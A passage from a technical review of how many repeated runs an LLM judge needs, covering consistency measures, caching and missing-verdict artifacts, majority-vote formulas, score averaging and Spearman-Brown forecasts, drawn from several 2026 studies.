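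The argument also holds for numerical scores. Researchers often summarize their consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single scores that comes from real differences between items. An ICC of 1 means that reruns add no noise. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, give an approximation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, for the standard error of an ICC of ρ measured with n items and k runs:

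√( 2(1 − ρ)²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]² / (nk(k − 1)) ).

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* reports an ICC of 0.748 from five runs on each of 20 solutions, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.87. Noise would account for about 40% of the variance in single scores at the lower end of that interval and 13% at the upper end. Fisher's approximation gives a standard error of 0.071 for this design. Scoring 50 solutions twice each would also have taken 100 calls, but would have reduced the standard error to about 0.062. Adding runs on the original 20 solutions could not have reduced it below 0.060, however many were added.

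Mondal and colleagues warn that intervals based on this approximation have poor statistical properties, particularly near an ICC of 1. The approximation is adequate for comparing designs, but the final report needs a better interval. An ICC also depends on how much the items differ. A judge with a given amount of noise will have a lower ICC on similar responses than on responses that range from terrible to excellent, which is another reason to sample from the real evaluation.

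### Stored replies, missing verdicts and changing models

A technical fault can make a judge look perfectly consistent. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analyzed about 350,000 scores from nine judges, with three runs per response. The requests went through a gateway, a service that passes them on to the companies running the models. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies of stored replies, so the judges' measured noise was zero.

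Anand caught the problem because the log included each response's identifier. Matching text would have been weaker evidence, since a judge at temperature zero can write the same short reply twice. Partial caching is harder to notice. If half the repeats in a two-run pilot are stored copies, a true pair disagreement of 10% will appear as 5%. Norman and colleagues turned off response caching for their consistency tests. Prompt caching is harmless here because it only avoids reprocessing the input, and the model still generates a new reply.

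Missing verdicts can make the consistency measured in a pilot too high or too low. In Anand's study, some reasoning models returned empty replies because the output limit left room only for a score. One judge failed so often on longer prompts that Anand had to drop it, along with 12 of the 50 questions. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning partly to avoid this failure.

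Suppose a judge returns A on 80% of runs and nothing on the other 20%. The pair disagreement is zero if the analyst discards the empty replies and 32% if the analyst counts them as a verdict. The 32% figure better describes what a user would experience.

The pilot needs to report the share of invalid replies next to the disagreement rate, because a judge that rarely returns a verdict can seem to agree with itself fairly well. On one benchmark, Feng and colleagues found that 81.74% of Claude Haiku's outputs were invalid, and they analyzed that case separately. At that rate, two runs would both be invalid at least two-thirds of the time, which would count as agreement. If the share is high, researchers should fix the prompt or the length limit and restart the pilot.

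The model may also change during the pilot. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, and describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026. Anand logged the model version, the time and a fingerprint of the prompt for every call. But the gateway handling the calls copied the model name from the request, so the log couldn't confirm which version had replied.

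The timing of the runs affects whether a change in the evaluator is detectable. If the pilot makes all the runs on one item before moving to the next, an update halfway through will look like a difference between items. Spreading each item's runs over several days allows pairs from the same day to be compared with pairs from different days. If the different-day pairs disagree more often, something has probably changed. Running the pilot items once more at the end of the full evaluation checks for later changes in the same way.

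### One common verdict and changing reasons

High agreement may also mean only that the judge gives nearly everything the same verdict. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested this kind of case at the software company Workday. Four models wrote 320 employee performance reviews and career statements from 80 invented profiles. The same models then judged every text against yes-or-no questions, such as whether it stayed within 200 words or had a constructive tone. Each judge assessed each text at temperature zero in separate series of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 runs, 90 in total.

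Average agreement exceeded 99% for every group of questions. On one question, whether a headline began with an active verb, agreement was 99.80% but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.523, which researchers usually call moderate.

Kappa was low because nearly every text passed, so chance alone would produce almost all of the agreement. Krippendorff's alpha falls for the same reason when one verdict dominates. Shergadwala regards the low kappa as a statistical artifact and prefers Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, which was 0.996.

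The judges repeated their verdicts, so a user checking similar texts can expect very few changes. But when failures are this rare, the data contain little evidence about whether a judge would identify the same failures every time. A pilot can fix this by adding texts that break the rule and reporting their results separately, so that they don't distort the average for ordinary texts.

Shergadwala also compared the reasons the judges gave. For each question, a program grouped similar reasons and calculated the share of runs in the largest group. For the question about the 200-word limit on performance reviews, that share was 19% across all 90 runs, because the judges kept reporting different word counts, such as 185 and 192. For a question that required finding a specific phrase in the text, the share was 99%.

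Shergadwala concludes that the judges invented counts to support a verdict of compliance. The judges may instead have estimated the length badly but returned the same verdict each time because their estimates stayed below 200. Either way, the agreement might not hold for texts of 195 or 205 words, so a pilot for a rule with a threshold should include items close to it. For word counts, Shergadwala recommends ordinary code instead of a judge.

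The share of runs in the largest group depends on the number of runs, much as the flip rate does. For the 200-word question, it was 33% in the series of five runs and 21% in the series of thirty. Five runs can't produce a share below 20%, even if every reason is different. On some other questions, the share rose with more runs. The grouping method may explain this, since additional reasons can join two separate groups. Comparisons of reasons therefore need the same number of runs on each side.

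### How many runs researchers have used

Three runs per item is a common choice. Anand used three because a single run can't separate a judge's random noise from its particular reaction to a response, though two would have been enough for that. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature zero with caching off, but they leave a principled justification for that number to future work. Their three to five runs covered 2,391 comparisons on MT-Bench and 350 on JudgeBench, enough to measure average consistency well. But even if the judge gave the same verdict five times on one comparison, it could still give a different verdict up to 45% of the time.

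Feng and colleagues need at least two calls per condition to remove the bias that random noise adds to their measure of prompt sensitivity. With four, they can also estimate the variance of the result without bias. They checked the estimates from smaller numbers of calls against a reference of 16 calls per condition.

The ten runs in *MÖVE* gave 95% intervals between 0.009 and 0.021 wide for the average of each measure. These intervals were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones. But models next to each other in the ranking often differed by about the width of an interval, so the ranking is more reliable for broad tiers than for exact positions.

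Yagubyan chose 50 runs to distinguish a real preference on a single question from chance. A judge with no preference will rarely give either response 33 or more of 50 votes, so a count that high is statistically significant. This design is reasonable for studying individual questions but inefficient for measuring average consistency, because the 8,700 calls in the main experiment covered only 29 questions.

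A team that needs both kinds of information can split its pilot. Three runs on 200 items would measure average consistency, and 30 or more runs on a few items would test the verdicts that matter individually. If the team picks those few items because their first three runs agreed, it should count only the new runs toward the bound.

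## How many votes settle a verdict

When an individual verdict matters, people often make it more dependable by running the judge several times and taking the most common verdict. This majority vote estimates the settled verdict, the one the judge would return most often over many runs. The number of runs needed depends on how often the judge returns that verdict.

### The majority-vote formula

Suppose a judge choosing between A and B returns A, its more likely verdict, with probability p on each run. With three runs, A wins the majority vote if all three return A, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) because the one B can come first, second or third. The total is 3p² − 2p³, or 89.6% when p is 80%.

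For any odd number of runs K, the probability that A wins is

P(A wins) = Σ C(K, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j),

where j goes from (K + 1)/2 to K, and C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the K runs return A. The table gives the results for several flip rates. The flip rate here is the long-run one, 1 − p.

| Flip rate | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | Runs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
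| 10% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% | 7 |
| 30% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 15 |
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | about 65 |
| 45% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% | about 270 |
| 48% | 52% | 53% | 54% | 55% | about 1,700 |

A few extra votes do a lot for an item with a flip rate of 20% and almost nothing for one at 45%.

The number of votes should normally be odd. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves that an even number is no better than the odd number just below it if a coin toss breaks ties. For example, a fourth vote can matter only when it turns a two-to-one lead into a tie. This happens to a lead for verdict A exactly as often as to a lead for verdict B, so the effects cancel.

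### Why close items need so many runs

Over K runs, the share of votes for A averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/K). A loses when its share falls below one half. To keep the chance of that at 5%, p has to be about 1.645 standard deviations above one half, which gives

K ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

Near an even split, p(1 − p) stays close to 0.25, so the number of runs needed depends almost entirely on the squared distance in the denominator. A flip rate of 40% is ten percentage points from an even split and requires about 65 runs. A flip rate of 45% is half as far from an even split and requires about four times as many. The distance is squared because the noise in the vote share shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

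A better way of counting votes can't avoid this. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that any method for finding the likelier of two verdicts at a fixed error rate needs an average number of runs that grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two probabilities. Rules that stop voting early can save many runs on easy items, but the same limit applies to close ones.

*BARS* also gives a guarantee for judges with more than two verdicts. If there are m possible verdicts and Δ is the gap in probability between the top two, a wrong verdict wins a vote of K runs with probability at most (m − 1)e^(−KΔ²/2). This bound is conservative, since for two verdicts split 60 to 40 it requires 150 runs to keep the chance of error to about 5%, when about 65 are enough.

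### Yagubyan's 50-run experiment

Yagubyan tested voting directly by having two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The questions covered ten kinds of task, including coding, mathematics, ethics and role-play. In each pair, GPT-4o-mini had written one answer and GPT-4o the other, and both answers were good. The prompt asked for a single label: A, B or tie.

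The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. Yagubyan then simulated smaller votes by drawing runs at random from each set of 50, with 500 draws for each vote size from 1 to 50, and measured how often a draw's majority matched the majority of all 50 runs.

A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. The next table shows how many runs it took to reach 90% and 95%. Yagubyan classed a question as easy if the two judges' average flip rate on it was below 10%.

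| Questions | Average flip rate | Runs for 90% | Runs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 13.6% | 3 | 11 |
| 14 easy | 2.9% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 hard | 23.6% | 15 | more than 50 |

High-variance questions needed 15 runs to reach 90% agreement, and even 50 runs did not bring them to 95%. The paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point because it gives 11 runs for 95% agreement, "rising to 15 for high-variance questions".

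### Why eleven runs and not three

If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, the majority of three votes would match the settled verdict 95% of the time. Yagubyan's judges needed more votes because their inconsistency was concentrated in a minority of questions. Of the 58 combinations of judge and question, 16 had flip rates above 20%, and these produced 77% of all votes against the majority. In the paper's question-by-question results, 25 combinations never varied, although its summary table lists only 18.

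Suppose, as an extreme case, that 70 items in 100 never change and the other 30 have a flip rate of 45%. The average flip rate is 13.5%, almost the same as Yagubyan's. Three votes would raise the average agreement with the settled verdict only from 86.5% to 87.2%, and reaching 95% would take more than 90 runs on each unstable item. To choose the number of votes, the user therefore needs to know how the flips are spread across items as well as the average flip rate.

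Which questions were unstable depended on the judge. On one writing question, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 44%, while GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict. GPT-4o-mini had the higher average flip rate on coding questions (39% against 22%), but GPT-4.1-mini had the higher rate on reasoning questions (32% against 11%). Both were below 5% on knowledge and role-play questions. A list of difficult questions made with one judge may therefore be of little use for another.

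On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, which it returned on 44% of runs, for a flip rate of 56%. That is below the 67% expected from a judge choosing at random among three verdicts, though Yagubyan describes it as worse than a fair coin. The number of runs needed to settle the verdict by voting depends on the tie's lead over the runner-up, which the flip rate doesn't show. If the other two verdicts, A and B, had 28% each, about 100 runs would be enough to establish the tie verdict with 95% probability. If one had 42% and the other 14%, it would take about 5,800.

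### How far the figure of eleven applies

Yagubyan drew the reference verdict from the same 50 runs as the smaller votes, so the results measure agreement with that sample, which may differ from the judge's settled verdict. On two questions, GPT-4o-mini split 27 to 23. If its true probabilities were 54% and 46%, a 50-run majority would pick the likelier verdict only about 71% of the time.

Eleven runs also seem slightly too few for Yagubyan's own data. Applying the majority-vote formula to the vote shares on each question gives about 90% for three runs, as reported, but about 94% for eleven. Reaching 95% takes nearly 20. The results for the hard questions also suggest that eleven is too few. They make up 15 of the 29 questions, and if they stay below 90% until the fifteenth run, the overall average at eleven runs can't be above 94.8%. With so few questions, one or two more with close votes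 would also have changed the number of runs needed considerably.

The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which raises the number of votes needed. On Arena-Hard, where the answers vary more in quality, two of Ayyagari's runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons. On average, a single run can't differ from the majority more often than two runs differ from each other, so one run of that judge would match the majority about 95% of the time. The minority of comparisons with unstable verdicts would still need many more runs.

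Both judges are also small, older models. Newer models can be more consistent, but not all are. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had judges identify the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong, three times for each of 20 failed or successful attempts. Two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer all three times on 15 and 19 of the 20 attempts, respectively. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 did so on fewer than half. The task allows many possible answers, so exact repetition is harder than in a choice between two responses.

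Finally, Yagubyan's shuffling of the answers may account for some of the flips. Norman and colleagues measured position bias in the same two models on MT-Bench and found that the rate at which they chose the first answer differed from 50% by about five percentage points. A judge would show that much bias if it decided one item in ten purely by position, always in the same direction, and had no bias on the rest. Shuffling would make the verdicts on those items appear random and add about five points to the average flip rate, more than a third of Yagubyan's 13.6%. The share could be larger on pairs as close as these.

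Yagubyan's evidence on position bias is hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan attributes to a preference for the first answer. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the answers labeled A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have preferred its own model family's answers.

### Items near an even split

It is rarely worth paying for 1,700 runs to find out which verdict leads on an item split 52 to 48, because the result would show only that the judge slightly favors one verdict under one prompt. When Yagubyan replaced the prompt with an equivalent one, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may have been noise, since each majority came from 20 runs, but a four-point lead is unlikely to hold if the prompt is reworded much.

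A more useful approach is to set a maximum number of runs in advance and declare a tie if neither verdict has a clear lead. With 15 runs, for example, the rule could require 12 votes for a winner. A judge with no preference would then produce a winner only about 3.5% of the time. But the rule would also declare a tie on about 35% of items with a flip rate of 20%, where the judge does have a preference. At a flip rate of 10%, it would declare a tie on fewer than 6%.

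Liu and colleagues tested the same idea in simulations where two leading answers shared 80% of the probability and eight others shared the rest. When the gap between the leaders was five percentage points or less, a majority vote over 200 runs still picked the wrong one 21% to 33% of the time. Their method can return no answer when there are too few runs for a reliable result. The user can then pay for more runs or send the item to a person or a different model.

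Another option is to report the vote share. Nine votes to six becomes 0.6, which can serve as a training label or as part of an average. The share preserves the size of the judge's preference, which a majority vote discards. If a judge leans 60 to 40 toward the same system on each of 100 items, the average vote share is 60%, but with enough runs, majority voting would give that system all 100 items.

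A tied vote may also mean that the judge is choosing by position. Feng and colleagues collected groups of four votes by giving the judge two versions of a prompt, each with the answers in both orders. With Qwen3.6-27B at temperature zero, 929 groups split evenly between the two answers. In 905 of them, the judge chose the answer listed first on all four calls. More runs would not have broken those ties. If the order had stayed fixed, the votes would have been unanimous, hiding the problem. Half the runs should therefore use each order, and the votes for each order should be recorded separately. This makes the total number of runs even, which allows ties, but those ties can reveal position bias.

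The rule for handling ties can change the conclusion of an evaluation. Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of evenly split votes from 19% to 39%. The lower temperature appeared to reduce accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when an unresolved vote counted as a failure, but to raise it by 8.0 points when a coin toss broke the even splits. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but they clearly differed from each other, by nearly ten points. Reports of voted accuracy should therefore state the tie rule.

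### What voting does for accuracy

Voting recovers the judge's preference, whether or not it is correct. If p is the probability that one run is correct, the same formula shows that voting raises accuracy on items where p is above one half and lowers it where p is below one half. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) notes that no number of samples can move a question from one group to the other. With unlimited votes, accuracy would equal the share of items on which the judge is right more often than wrong, plus half the share on which it is equally likely to be right or wrong.

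Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, observed both effects. Their judges decided whether a long research report or a record of an AI agent's coding session met one specific requirement, and human annotators supplied the correct answers. For 20% of the requirements on the coding sessions, GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong. On those requirements, its verdict was correct 10.5% of the time with one vote, 6.5% with three and 2.4% with seven. Some of this decline was inevitable, because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to sort the requirements and to test the voting. But the model's overall score also eventually fell. Compared with one vote, it was 0.6 points higher with three votes and 3.6 points lower with nine.

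For most judges, right answers outnumber wrong ones, and voting gives a modest gain. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured this gain on the SummaC summaries. The scores are balanced accuracies in percent, which average a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries with its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | One run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
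| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the majority verdict was more accurate than the best of the three runs. Turning sampling off made these judges' verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate than an average single run, and so less accurate than the majority verdict.

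Peng and colleagues found gains of a similar size with six newer judges. Three votes changed scores by −0.2 to +0.9 points on research reports and by +0.4 to +3.3 points on coding sessions. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes, and they recommend starting in that range. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), three rounds of voting raised a judge's correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five rounds did slightly worse than three.

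Voting sometimes improves accuracy little, if at all. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on questions about legal documents and found that voting over three identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points.

A pilot can show in advance how much voting could help. For a judge with two possible verdicts, Liu proves that three votes can't change accuracy by more than half the rate at which two runs disagree, so if two runs differ on 4% of items, accuracy can rise or fall by at most two points. In one of Liu's tests, two runs of a small Qwen model at a temperature of 0.2 disagreed on about 0.6% of examples, which limited the possible gain to less than half a point even after allowing for sampling error.

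If the correct answers are known for the pilot items, two runs per item may also show that voting will help. Three votes will raise average accuracy if items with exactly one correct run are more than twice as common as items with two wrong runs. For example, if both runs are right on 70 items in 100, one is right on 22, and neither is right on 8, three votes would improve the average because 22 is more than twice 8, provided the pilot's proportions hold for the full set. Liu checked the method on two deliberately noisy setups, where it predicted gains of at least 0.7 points. A third call to each model produced gains of 3.2 and 4.7 points.

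The judge that is best with one run may not be best with five. In Liu's tests, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2 was 0.9 points less accurate than Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.2 when each ran once. With five votes each, Phi was 1.0 point more accurate. Its errors varied more from run to run, so voting removed more of them.

A lopsided vote is only weak evidence that the verdict is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the correlation between models' agreement with themselves and the correctness of their majority answers in 12 combinations of settings. It was positive every time but never exceeded 0.6. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which varied the wording of financial questions, 60% of wrong answers came from cases where the model was at least 80% consistent.

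Collecting more verdicts also may not correct a judge's preference between whole systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of AI systems where human voters had a clear favorite. With 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human preference on 22 pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed to match it on 16, no matter how many of its verdicts the researchers used. For those 16 pairs, changing the judge would have helped far more than adding verdicts.

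## How many runs fix an average score

When a judge gives numerical scores, people usually average several runs instead of taking a vote. The average of k runs still varies from one set of runs to the next, with a standard error of

s / √k,

where s is the standard deviation of the judge's scores on one item across runs. About 95% of the time, the average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the judge's long-run average. Keeping it within a margin of m points therefore takes

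k = (1.96 × s / m)².

Yagubyan also had judges score each response 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10, and reports a within-question variance of 0.359, so s is about 0.6 points. A single score has a margin of about 1.2 points either way, so a judge that gives an 8 in one run could have a long-run average of 7 or 9. It takes 6 runs to narrow the margin to half a point, 23 to narrow it to a quarter of a point, and 138 to narrow it to a tenth.

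These numbers are probably a little high. Yagubyan pooled the two judges' scores, and noise makes up 44.7% of the pooled variance, which is more than for either judge separately (42.5% and 22.6%). This suggests that the figure of 0.359 includes some differences between the judges or between the two responses to a question, as well as differences between runs.

An average variance also hides differences between items. If a judge's scores on one response have a standard deviation of one point, it takes 16 runs to estimate the average score with a half-point margin of error.

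The formula works best when s comes from a pilot with many items. A user who estimates s from the same six runs needs a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96, because six scores estimate the spread only roughly. If s is 0.6, the margin widens from about 0.5 to 0.63.

### Comparing two responses

The difference between two average scores contains the noise of both, so its variance is twice as large as that of either one. Keeping the same margin therefore takes twice as many runs for each response, which makes four times as many calls in total as for a single average. The table uses Yagubyan's variance.

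| 95% margin | Runs for one response | Runs per response for a difference | Total calls for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.25 points | 23 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1 points | 138 | 276 | 552 |

The average scores of Yagubyan's closely matched responses differed by 0.19 points on a typical question with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. With 50 runs per response, the margin of error on the difference between two averages is about 0.23, so 50 runs can distinguish the 0.36 gap from zero but not the 0.19 gap. Part of the smaller gap may be noise, because Yagubyan ignored which response scored higher and random variation therefore could not cancel out across questions. Two equally good responses would still have shown an average gap of about 0.1.

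If the margin of error equals the true gap, the chance of detecting that gap is only 50%. To detect a gap of 0.36 points 80% of the time, the judge would have to score each response 44 times. A gap of 0.19 points would take 157 runs per response.

Small amounts of noise can therefore change which candidate scores highest when the candidates are similar. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight successive outputs for each of 39 tables, and repeated this three times in total. All three scores were identical for 68.6% of the outputs, and the highest and lowest were only 2.58 points apart on average. But the same output or outputs scored highest in all three rounds for only 16 of the 39 tables.

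Choosing the highest score also introduces a bias. If eight outputs are equally good and the judge scores each once, the winning score will be about 1.4 standard deviations too high on average, because the output with the largest upward error wins. Scoring the winner again and reporting only the new scores removes the bias.

### Averages over a whole benchmark

A benchmark average needs far fewer runs per item. With n fixed items and k runs of each, the judge contributes s / √(nk) to the standard error.

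*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, shows how small this contribution can be. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 10% and 14% of the answers received more than one score, but no model's average varied by more than 0.0017. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.346 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.280, a gap nearly 40 times as large, so one run was enough to rank these models.

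*MÖVE* reports ten runs on 200 items per task. On a scale from 0 to 1, an item's score had an average standard deviation across runs of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the measure. If every item had a standard deviation of 0.05, the average score over all 200 items would have a standard error of 0.0035 with one run and 0.0011 with ten.

That precision applies only to the judge being measured. On faithfulness, which measures whether an answer keeps to its source, GPT-4o mini's scores averaged 0.823 and Mistral Large 3's averaged 0.898.

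### Single-run reliability and the Spearman-Brown formula

A margin in points doesn't show whether the noise is large compared with the differences between responses. The intraclass correlation (ICC) does.

If S is the variance of the real differences between items and N is the variance of the judge's noise, single-run reliability is r₁ = S / (S + N). Averaging k runs divides the noise variance by k and leaves the real differences unchanged, so the reliability of the average is

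r = S / (S + N/k) = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from the statistics of psychological testing. Solving it for the number of runs gives

k = r(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r)).

A reliability of 0.9 means that real differences account for 90% of the variance in the averages. It also means that the averages from two separate sets of k runs by the judge would correlate at about 0.9.

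Yagubyan reports single-run ICCs of 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the formula, GPT-4o-mini needs 0.9 × 0.425 / (0.575 × 0.1) = 6.65 runs to reach 0.9, which rounds up to 7. The table adds the lowest and highest ICCs from *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), in which four newer judges scored 18 simulated counseling sessions in Japanese.

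| Single-run reliability | Runs for 0.8 | Runs for 0.9 | Runs for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (lowest in the counseling study) | 9 | 19 | 39 |
| 0.575 (GPT-4o-mini) | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.774 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.96 (highest in the counseling study) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kiuchi and colleagues ran each judge three times. That was more than enough where the ICC was 0.96, but where it was 0.33, the average of three runs had a reliability of only about 0.6.

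The run counts are only as accurate as the ICC used to calculate them. Yagubyan's ICC for GPT-4o-mini comes from 58 responses. By Fisher's approximation, its 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.67, so reaching 0.9 could take from 5 to 10 runs. The true range is probably wider, because the approximation treats the two responses to each question as unrelated.

Highly reliable scores can also be too high or too low. In the counseling study, all four judges gave higher scores than a panel of 15 experts. On a five-point scale for overall quality, they exceeded the panel's average by 1.17 points (Claude Opus 4.8) to 1.93 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

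Some studies report the reliability of an average instead of a single run. *CoEval* (2026), for instance, uses an ICC for the average of a panel of judges, so judges take the place of runs in the Spearman-Brown formula. An ICC of 0.8 for an average of three scores corresponds to only 0.57 for a single score. Using 0.8 as r₁ would make a planned evaluation look far more reliable than it is.

### McDonald's omega

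The same ambiguity affects one of the earlier studies of judges' reruns. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) had three small open models pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions from three benchmarks. Each model judged every question 100 times. The paper summarizes the results with McDonald's omega, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test all measure the same thing. Here, each run takes the place of a test question.

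With independent errors, omega is

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ),

where λ is the strength of the link between a run's verdict and the judge's underlying verdict, and θ is the variance of the run's noise. Omega allows some questions in a test to be better indicators than others. That flexibility has little use for reruns, because all runs of one judge are interchangeable. With the same λ and θ for each of n runs, the formula becomes

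ω = nλ² / (nλ² + θ),

which is the Spearman-Brown formula for the average of n runs.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's formula sums over all 100 runs, so as written, their omega measures the reliability of the pooled set, not of a single run. Pooling 100 runs makes even a very noisy judge look reliable. A single-run reliability of 0.05 gives a pooled omega of 0.84, and 0.2 gives 0.96.

On a simpler task, where the judge had a reference answer and marked responses correct or incorrect, omega was about 0.99 for all three judges, which Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call "remarkably high". If they pooled 100 runs there too, an omega of 0.99 would correspond to a reliability of about 0.5 for a single run, meaning half the variance in its scores would be noise.

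On the harder task, a set of difficult reasoning questions called BIG-Bench Hard, Starling-LM-7B-beta had an omega of 0.702 at temperature 1. That is acceptable by the paper's rule of thumb. For 100 pooled runs, though, an omega of 0.702 implies a single-run reliability of about 0.02, which is almost pure noise.

A value that low is hard to believe, and the estimates may be wrong. Omega requires numerical scores, but the verdicts were letters from A to E with no natural order, so the result depends on how the letters are converted to numbers. Each benchmark also had fewer questions than runs, too few to estimate a separate λ and θ for each run. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's omegas are therefore a poor basis for choosing a number of runs.

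### Fifty runs of a lecture board

*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion, 2026) reports an experiment to find the right number of runs. The researchers, at Bar-Ilan University, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score images of physics and mathematics lecture boards from 1 to 10 on readability, organization and visual elements. They first had it score one image 5,000 times. For readability, it gave a 9 on 4,324 runs and an 8 on the other 676.

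They then drew random subsets of different sizes and measured how much the subset averages varied. The variation fell roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the subset size, as theory predicts. They judged the curve to be nearly flat at around 50 runs and used that number for each of the 2,645 images, or about 132,000 calls in total.

Quadrupling the runs always halves the error, whether from 5 to 20 or from 500 to 2,000, so the curve has no natural stopping point at 50 or anywhere else. Where it seems to flatten depends on how far the graph extends. It seems to flatten at about 50 runs on a graph that ends at 5,000, but much earlier on a graph that ends at 50.

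The published score counts show what the team gained by choosing 50. The table gives the 95% margin in points.

| Measure | Standard deviation of one run | 10 runs | 50 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.34 | 0.212 | 0.095 | 0.047 |
| Organization | 0.34 | 0.213 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| Visual elements | 0.51 | 0.315 | 0.141 | 0.070 |

With 50 runs, the margin is therefore about 0.1 points on two measures and 0.14 on the third. That is reasonable, but a team that can accept a margin of 0.25 points would need only 8 runs for readability and 16 for visual elements.

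The margins also come from a single image, which the team had picked as a good example. In an earlier trial with a simpler prompt, scores for a worse board had a standard deviation of 0.75. Fifty runs would give that board a margin of about 0.21, and it would take about 240 runs to match the 0.095 margin for readability.

Fifty runs were probably far more than Hirschenberger and colleagues needed for their main purpose, which was to compare whole courses with an average of 47 images each. If a single readability score typically has a standard deviation of 0.34, the judge's noise would give a course average a standard error of only 0.05 with one run per image. The selection of images contributes a larger error, roughly 0.08 to 0.09, which rerunning the judge doesn't reduce.

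Steadier scores did not agree better with human ratings either. Four people rated 100 of the images. The model's scores for organization, one of the two steadier measures in the 5,000-run test, had a correlation of just 0.12 with the raters' average. Its scores for visual elements, the noisiest measure, had a correlation of 0.65, about as high as the raters' agreement with one another.

### Forecasting from a pilot

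A team can use the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate from a small pilot how many runs the full evaluation needs. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested such forecasts on data from three other research groups, using a preregistered analysis plan. The data were language models' repeated answers to questions and benchmark tasks, not judges' scores.

For each test, Żatuchin estimated the variance between items and the noise variance from ten runs, then used them to predict the reliability of an average of some number of runs. A prediction succeeded if it was within 0.05 of the observed correlation between two separate averages of that many runs. Predictions succeeded in 37 of the 39 tests, and Żatuchin classed the other two as partial successes.

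Only ten of the 39 tests covered predictions for many more runs than the pilot had. They used a dataset in which ChatGPT answered the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a test of political views, 100 times under each of five personas. Predictions from the first ten rounds of the reliability of 20-round and 50-round averages were off by at most 0.038. The other 29 tests used datasets with only ten runs, so the formula was checked on the same runs that supplied the estimates. Some of these tests were also easy to pass. In one dataset, the average of five runs had a reliability above 0.99 for every model, which left little room for error.

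The formula should also work for judges, since it requires only that the runs be independent and that the judge stay the same. But the evidence that it does is indirect.

For a reliability of 0.8, Żatuchin's rule is

k = 4 × noise variance / variance between items,

and for 0.9 the multiplier is 9. This is the Spearman-Brown formula in another form. Żatuchin suggests 0.8 for decisions about groups of prompts and 0.9 for decisions about individual ones.

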